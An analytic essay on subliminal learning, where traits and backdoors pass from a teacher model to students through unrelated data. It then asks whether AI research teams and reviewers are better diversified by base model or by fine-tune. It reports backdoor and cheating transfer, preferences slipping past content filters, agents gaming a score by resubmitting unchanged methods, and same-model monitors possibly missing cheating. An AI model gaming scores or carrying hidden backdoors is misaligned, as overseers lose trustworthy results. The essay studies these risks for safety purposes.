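Cloud and colleagues saw strong, consistent effects when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and less consistent effects in open models. OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method, so nobody outside the company can tell which training choices produced the GPT results. The preference generally did not transfer between models with different bases, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

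The same process can transfer traits that matter more to a review panel than a favorite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, then trained a copy of the original model on the fine-tuned model's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The copy's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when the researchers limited LoRA to the attention layers of both models. A control trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

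In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess and trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A backdoor, which is a behavior that appears only after a trigger, also passed from teacher to student. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts but never for prompts with male names. These experiments show that skills and bad habits can pass through unrelated data, but they don't show whether a student also picks up the teacher's particular factual mistakes.

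### Why shared starting weights help

A simplified version of a proof by Cloud and colleagues shows why a student that shares its teacher's starting weights can inherit the teacher's traits from unrelated data. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights after training, where δ is small. On input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by approximately J(x)δ, where J(x) measures how strongly each output responds to each weight.

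If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

ηJᵀJδ

where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student toward the teacher, take the dot product with δ:

δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher in this sense, whatever inputs the developer uses. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the two Js no longer combine into a square, and the step could move the student toward the teacher or away from it.

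Cloud and colleagues also showed this in a small image network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs. They trained a teacher to recognize digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to classify digits even though its training included no images of them.

The theorem guarantees the direction in which the student moves, but the movement could be too small to notice. It also doesn't exactly describe the cat experiment, because the prompted teacher has the same weights as its student.

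### What carries the signal

Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal learning still occurs without the entangled tokens. They traced it to divergent tokens, which occur at the few positions where teachers with different preferences would continue a sequence differently. If a teacher that prefers cats would write 417 where another would write 412, the last digit carries information about the preference. When the researchers excluded these tokens from training, subliminal learning disappeared.

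*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines how a student turns the signal in divergent tokens into a preference. It found that the system prompt acts much like a constant vector added to the teacher's activations, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, and undoing the student's change in that direction removed more than half of the preference.

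According to this explanation, the same vector affects both animal preferences and numbers, but its effect on numbers is specific to the model. Blank and colleagues tested this by steering one model with its own vector and checking whether it got better at predicting another model's numbers. Steering OLMo-3-7B-Instruct made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, but steering helped in every case between OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and its sibling OLMo-3-7B-Think. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can still pick up hidden signals in the outputs of a sibling that was fine-tuned differently, although the test measured prediction, not whether a preference transferred.

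Blank and colleagues also found that an animal's vector predicts whether the preference will transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the vectors for rabbits and frogs had no effect, and neither preference passed to the student model. But in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) transferred both preferences strongly in the same model by choosing a different LoRA rank and learning rate. A failed transfer may therefore depend on the training settings as much as on the trait.

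### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of low-rank training. They varied the rank and found that the effect was strongest at intermediate values.

| LoRA rank | Cat | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 1.3% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 10.9% | 20.8% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
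| 64 | 10.6% | 21.4% | 46.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 22.0% |

The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. A student trained at rank 32 under Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. Turning LoRA on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles.

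Feng and colleagues attribute the peak in transfer to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. On 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

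With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, as did every LoRA rank tested. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times was much less effective at high ranks. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorize a small dataset when its updates are loosely constrained, whereas tighter constraints or more data push it toward a simpler solution, which here is the teacher's preference. In support of this explanation, penalizing large weights raised a rank-128 student from 0% to about 80%.

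These results refute the claim that the effect needs LoRA, but Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer. A developer would more often choose the one that best predicts held-out data. When Feng and colleagues chose rates that way, cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but owls and dogs transferred little at any rank. They also tested their students with the default prompt used in training, so their results don't contradict Nief and colleagues' finding about mismatched prompts. A hidden trait could go unnoticed in a test but appear under the prompt a company uses.

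### Transfer between different bases

Recent experiments show that a student can inherit a bias from a teacher with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that the two must share starting weights, because otherwise they won't connect the same biases with the same changes in the numbers. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on one million sequences written by a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

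Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the things two copies of a model have in common by using small Pythia and OLMo models whose pretraining differed in the random starting weights, the order of the text or the text itself. For each kind of pair, they counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The last column covers only those students and compares each with its matched control.

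| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

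Transfer occurred in every condition, but it was far stronger when the teacher and student came from the same model. Some of the signal lies in how often the teacher used each number, which is simpler than the theorem might suggest. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer remained in Pythia, but 5% to 36% in OLMo.

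With soft labels, by contrast, on-policy distillation passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, some with as many as 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of the pairs, the student learned more from the other model than from a teacher made from its own base. Much of this inheritance may not be very hidden, though, since soft labels include the teacher's probability for "bear" even when the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter Pythia to a larger one, but some transfer remained between copies of the same model.

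Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one base model to another. In phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes any answer that seems to refer to that preference. Draganov and colleagues found that the preference still reached students from other model families. Feng and colleagues examined the data from a teacher that preferred Catholicism and found that about one answer in 200 contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence". Students trained on a newly generated set of answers with a stricter filter named Catholicism about half as often at rank 1. At least part of the transfer therefore came from visible hints that the first filter had missed.

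### Relatives by descent and by training

Models fine-tuned from the same base probably pass hidden traits to each other more easily than unrelated models do, at least when one trains on text the other generated. Most of the evidence comes from students that start as exact copies of the teacher before its fine-tuning. Two models that have already had long, separate fine-tuning may pass traits less easily, and the OLMo test is only indirect evidence about them. When the student trains on soft labels, a shared base does not consistently help transfer.

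The risk comes from training, because subliminal learning changes the student's weights. A model that only reads and reviews a sibling's report keeps the same weights. But if a company fine-tunes the next version of the reviewer on its models' work, a flaw in one sibling could pass to the reviewer even after the company has removed every visible example of the flaw.

Distillation can also make models from different bases partly related. DeepSeek fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on outputs from R1. Someone classifying models by base would count these two as independent, even though both learned to reason from the same examples. Shared teachers may also explain some of the errors that different companies' models have in common, particularly where a company doesn't disclose what it trained on.

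Suppose students of one teacher each copy its answer on a random share c of questions and otherwise judge independently, with the same error rate as the teacher. Each student's errors then have a correlation of c with the teacher's. Two students copy the teacher on the same question with probability c², so their errors have a correlation of c² with each other. If c is 0.6, that correlation is 0.36, and ten students from ten different bases would be equivalent to about 2.4 independent judges. Real students would also share some mistakes for other reasons, such as similar pretraining text.

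Researchers could compare the influence of the base with that of the teacher by training each of two base models on the outputs of each of two teachers. Among the four resulting students, some pairs would share only a base and others only a teacher. If students with the same teacher had more mistakes in common than students with the same base, someone choosing a panel of models would need to know each model's teacher as well as its base.

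## Whether to diversify an AI research workforce by base model or by fine-tune

Some developers now give research projects to teams of AI agents. The agents could be copies of one model, sibling models fine-tuned for different jobs, or models from different bases. Models from different bases probably share fewer mistakes, but a developer usually has one model that is better than the alternatives, so using a more independent model often means using a less capable one. Whether independence or capability matters more depends on the job and on whether anyone can check the result.

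### How developers staff research teams now

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from Anthropic, describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in small open models. Five agents worked on each behavior in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and posted the score to a forum where the others could build on it. For all ten behaviors, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

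All five research agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents surveyed the literature beforehand, Opus 4.8 approved the code for each method, and Sonnet 4.6 ran and graded the final behavioral audits. It isn't clear from the names whether Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 share a base model, but the researchers and the code reviewer were the same model with the same fine-tuning.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier project in which Anthropic used Claude to research how to supervise models smarter than people. The team consisted of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Jengar's news report *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026).

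Chen and colleagues also measured the variety of the agents' ideas. They sorted the proposed methods into families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of methods in family i. If a team uses five families equally often, the entropy is 2.32 bits. If 98% of its methods come from one family and 2% from another, it is only 0.14 bits, and a team with one idea has an entropy of zero.

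On some problems the agents' methods varied very little. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization. Across the ten behaviors, variety in methods stayed flat or fell slightly while scores rose, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between variety and performance.

Adding variety deliberately had mixed results. Giving the five agents different starting ideas from human researchers didn't improve their scores. In two other runs, an agent could only try methods that an AI judge rated as novel. These runs matched or beat ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In the behavioral audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

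This is only weak evidence against using several base models. Apart from the human ideas, all the variety came from one model, and all five agents read the same literature survey, which steered them toward established methods. The agents could also abandon a human idea after giving it a fair try. An agent built on another base model might have kept proposing different methods throughout the run, or might have read the same survey and made the same choices.

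### Rescue and damage

A second model can correct the first one's mistakes, but its votes can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, keeps separate accounts of these two effects. If the primary model has accuracy p, the second model has accuracy q, and their errors have a correlation of φ, then

rescue = q(1 − p) − φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

damage = rescue + (p − q)

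Rescue is the share of questions that only the second model gets right, and damage is the share that only the primary gets right. The first term in the rescue formula is what rescue would be if the two models' errors were independent, and the second subtracts the reduction caused by their tendency to make the same mistakes. Damage exceeds rescue by exactly the accuracy gap, because the models' scores differ only on questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong.

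If a primary model is 80% accurate, a sibling might be equally accurate and have errors that correlate with the primary model's at 0.8. For a model from a different base, that correlation might be 0.5. These correlations are invented, since few studies have compared specialist siblings on the same questions.

| Second model | Accuracy | φ | Rescue | Damage | Estimated change from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
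| Sibling | 80% | 0.8 | 3.2% | 3.2% | +0.6 points |
| Outside model | 80% | 0.5 | 8.0% | 8.0% | +1.4 points |
| Outside model | 76% | 0.5 | 6.7% | 10.7% | +0.5 points |
| Outside model | 70% | 0.5 | 4.8% | 14.8% | −0.8 points |

The 70% outside model could correct more of the primary's mistakes than the sibling could (4.8% versus 3.2%). But it is wrong on 14.8% of questions that the primary gets right, so the developer needs a good way to tell which model is right.

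The last column assumes that the models vote. In Ali's experiments, each model answered every question 24 times, and the second model's votes each counted two thirds as much as the primary's. Suppose the primary gives a wrong answer 13 times and the right one 11 times, while the second model gives the right one 20 times and the same wrong one four times. The right answer wins by 24.3 votes to 15.7. If the primary had given the wrong answer all 24 times, the second model could not have changed the result. Voting therefore corrects errors on questions where the primary's own answers varied.

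On SuperGPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, voting produced an average of about 34% of the possible rescues and 17% of the possible damage across 45 pairs of open models. The estimates in the table use these rates. With them, an outside model with a correlation of 0.5 would need about 74% accuracy to help at all, and about 76% to help as much as the sibling.

These estimates are rough. The SuperGPQA rates ranked pairs of models fairly well when Ali applied them to two other tests, but they predicted the size of the gains poorly. The rates may also differ for siblings, which Ali did not analyze separately. But any gain in the experiments comes on top of what repeated sampling provides, because the primary already votes over its own 24 answers.

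Error correlation alone poorly predicted which pairs would gain, explaining at most 9% of the variation on any of the three tests. One reason is that a gap in accuracy limits how high the correlation can be. If one model is 80% accurate and the other 70%, the maximum correlation is 0.76, so a correlation of 0.5 is about two thirds of that.

Ali's third test most resembles research work. The models used software tools over many steps to investigate digital evidence, such as disk images and network traffic. Voting improved only seven of 45 pairs and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on average. The two best models scored 31.1% and 22.4%, and voting at the usual weights scored half a point below the stronger model alone. Cutting the weaker model's weight to between one twelfth and one sixth raised the result to 1.5 points above the stronger model, because the weaker model's votes then mattered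 only when the stronger model's own votes were almost evenly split. The gain came from two questions, so it may not be reliable.

### Teams of different models

Agents on a research team can also read each other's reasoning, which might help them decide who is right. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested this with 80 teams of three open models, each from a different developer or model generation. The models answered separately, read each other's answers and revised their own twice, and then voted. For comparison, the same three models gave nine independent answers in total and voted without discussion.

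Voting without discussion scored 89.4%, slightly better than debate at 88.4%. Debate also uses more tokens, because each model rereads the other models' answers in every round. In teams of copies of one model, debate used about 3.4 times as many tokens as independent voting and was no more accurate.

The results followed the members' ability. The table shows the average over four tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

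| Team | Debate | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| One strong, two weak | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Three middling | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| Three weak | 75.6% | 76.7% |

A strong model might do better alone than in a team with two weak ones. Qwen3-14B, one of the strong models, averaged 91.5% on the same tests with a single answer. Some weaker teams beat their best member by ten points or more, but that comparison is between many answers and one, and voting over repeated samples from a single model also improves its results.

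All 80 teams in the table were mixed, so it doesn't show whether a mixed team beats a uniform team of equal ability. The best evidence for mixing is that when the first vote produced a wrong majority, mixed teams overturned it by the end of the debate 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Dissent from a model with a different base apparently makes it easier for a team to abandon a mistake.

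The difference may partly reflect ability, because a mixed team can include a strong model that correctly disagrees with two weaker ones. Debate can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Ferreira and colleagues tested ten mixed teams with different numbers of rounds, and accuracy rose from 84.6% after the first answers to 87.4% after two rounds of discussion. If those teams had corrected 63.7% of their wrong answers and kept all their right ones, they would have reached about 94%.

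None of these experiments tested siblings fine-tuned for different roles. Ferreira and colleagues tried a substitute that requires no training, prompting copies of one model with different personas. This generally lowered accuracy, most of all when the personas were nearly identical. Fine-tuning might do better, but the paper lists fine-tuned styles among the possibilities it leaves untested.

### Ideas, experiments and reviews

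An outside model is least risky as a source of ideas. If a team tests every idea and keeps the best, a bad idea wastes a test but doesn't displace a good one. In the invented case, suppose each percentage is the share of research problems that a model's ideas can solve. With a perfect test, the primary and the sibling together would solve 83.2% of the problems, and the primary and the 70% outside model would solve 84.8%. The weaker model is now the better addition because the team discards its bad ideas.

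Idea generators may not need to be the strongest models. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 make training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% in the behavioral audits, close to the released Opus 4.8's 72%. But variety had no clear benefit in their main experiments, so adding a first outside agent is worth trying mainly when the existing agents keep proposing the same method and scores have stopped rising.

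The best model should run most experiments, because a long experiment can fail at any step and small differences in reliability compound. An agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time gets through 20 steps without an error 82% of the time, while one that is 98% reliable does so only 67% of the time. A sibling fine-tuned on the developer's own software may do even better, and its similarity to the other agents does little harm if tests catch its errors. For an important result, though, a model with a different base could rebuild the experiment from the written description, which might expose a misunderstanding that every sibling shares.

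Independence matters most in reviewing, because a reviewer adds little if it overlooks the same flaws as the author. Goel and colleagues' finding that AI judges favor models similar to themselves is a reason to choose a reviewer built on a different base model. An experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, in which AI judges compared claims in biographies with reference articles, also supports this choice. OpenAI's two open judge models differ sixfold in size, yet their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs of judges from different developers scored between 0.32 and 0.57. The OpenAI judges may have agreed because both were right, and there were no human ratings to check this against, but the second judge clearly added little new information.

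A reviewer can also be somewhat weaker than the author, as long as the author doesn't have to accept its objections. Finding a counterexample is often easier than producing the original argument, and the author can then check it. A reviewer that is too weak will raise so many false objections that people stop reading them.

Adding an outside model as a reviewer is also cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that inference for one agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the GPUs for their experiments. An outside reviewer at the same rate would add $192 if it worked throughout, and less if it read only the most promising results. But using a competitor's model means sending the competitor unpublished research, and an open model avoids this problem but may be less capable.

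Fine-tunes of one base model are cheaper to maintain than models built on different bases, since LoRA fine-tunes can share one stored copy of the base and usually work with the same software. Pretraining a second base just to get a more independent reviewer would be hard to justify, since adding base models removed few errors in Sadrtdinov and colleagues' image experiments.

### Work that people can check and work they can't

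The case for a weaker outside model depends on how well the team can tell its good corrections from its bad ones. Let a be the probability that the team accepts a right correction, and g the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The change in accuracy is then

a × rescue − g × damage

For the outside model with 70% accuracy, this is positive only if a is more than about three times g. The ratio of a to g must be about seven for the outside model to be a better choice than the sibling. Voting had a ratio of about two in Ali's experiments, so voting can't make good use of such a model. The ratio could easily exceed seven for a program that reliably checks a proof or runs a complete set of tests.

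When work can be checked, a developer can therefore choose a second model for the mistakes it might correct, even if it is considerably weaker than the best model. The developer could instead spend the same money on more attempts by the best model. More attempts are better if the best model sometimes finds the answer, but an outside model is more useful if the best model's attempts all fail in the same way.

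However, few checks are complete. In Chen and colleagues' study, an automatic test rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, but drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points could pass. All ten of the chosen methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The study's monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. Because the monitor used Claude to judge Claude's work, it may have missed cheating that a different model would have caught.

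Much of research requires judgments that no program can check, such as whether a benchmark measures what matters, whether a conclusion follows from the data, or which project to start next. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to this kind of work. The first version of their paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and specifies well-characterized failures.

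Without a check, a vote between a strong model and a much weaker one is likely to do harm, but a person can still use their disagreements to choose which cases to examine. The following example uses the invented models and assumes that a person examines every case in which exactly one of the two was right.

| Second model | Cases to examine, per 100 | Primary's 20 mistakes found | Cases examined per mistake |
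|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling, 80% | 6.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Outside model, 80% | 16.0 | 8.0 | 2 |
| Outside model, 70% | 19.7 | 4.8 | about 4 |

The equally able outside model finds two and a half times as many mistakes as the sibling, with the same effort per mistake. The weaker outside model finds one and a half times as many as the sibling but takes twice the effort per mistake. In open-ended work, the models could also expose a mistake by giving two different wrong answers, a case the table leaves out. Even so, both models would often give the same wrong answer, so a person would need to check some cases in which they agree.

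The choice of reviewer can change a study's conclusion. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether personas made biographies less accurate. Scores from Google's judge model showed a clear loss of 7.4 points, while scores from OpenAI's two judges showed no significant loss. A team that used only OpenAI's judges would have reported no effect, and the second judge would have seemed to confirm the first. For work that can't be checked, an outside reviewer is worth having if its ability is close to the author's, and a person should resolve any disagreements instead of putting them to a vote.

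### What a trial on real research would have to measure

A trial could keep the authors the same and compare the four main choices of reviewer: another copy of the author model, a sibling fine-tuned to review, an outside model of nearly equal ability, and a weaker outside model. The outside models should be trained on the same reviewing examples as the sibling. Otherwise, the results would mix the effect of practice at reviewing, which might help the sibling, with the effect of its similarity to the author, which might hurt it. A second experiment could vary the authors instead, to test whether a mixture of base models produces better ideas.

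The projects would need answers that the researchers know but the models don't. They could use unpublished studies that people have already replicated, and reports with errors that people have inserted. The errors should include faulty reasoning and unsuitable benchmarks as well as bugs in code, since a program can catch many bugs without a reviewer. People should write the errors because a model's own errors might be unusually easy or hard for its siblings to find.

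For each reviewer, the trial would have to record:

- how many of the author's errors it finds, including those the author still misses when it reviews its own work again;
- how many false objections it raises, and how often the team accepts them;
- how often the final conclusion is right, according to experts who don't know which team wrote it;
- the total cost in tokens, computing time and human attention.

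The first two measurements are the research equivalents of rescue and damage. The trial should report them separately for each role and for checkable and uncheckable work, because an average could hide a reviewer that finds bugs well but judges conclusions badly. It should also check for harmful shortcuts, because a team could score higher while behaving worse. In another study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

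Every team should have the same budget, and the researchers would need to confirm that every model had enough room for its answer. In Ferreira and colleagues' first results, debate between copies of one model scored 1.84 points below independent voting, but almost all of that gap disappeared once models with long transcripts had enough room to respond.

The trial would also have to be fairly large. If a sibling finds 50% of the inserted errors and an outside model finds 60%, the researchers would need nearly 400 errors per reviewer for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the errors are independent and each reviewer sees different ones. Giving both reviewers the same reports would reduce that number and show which errors only one of them found.
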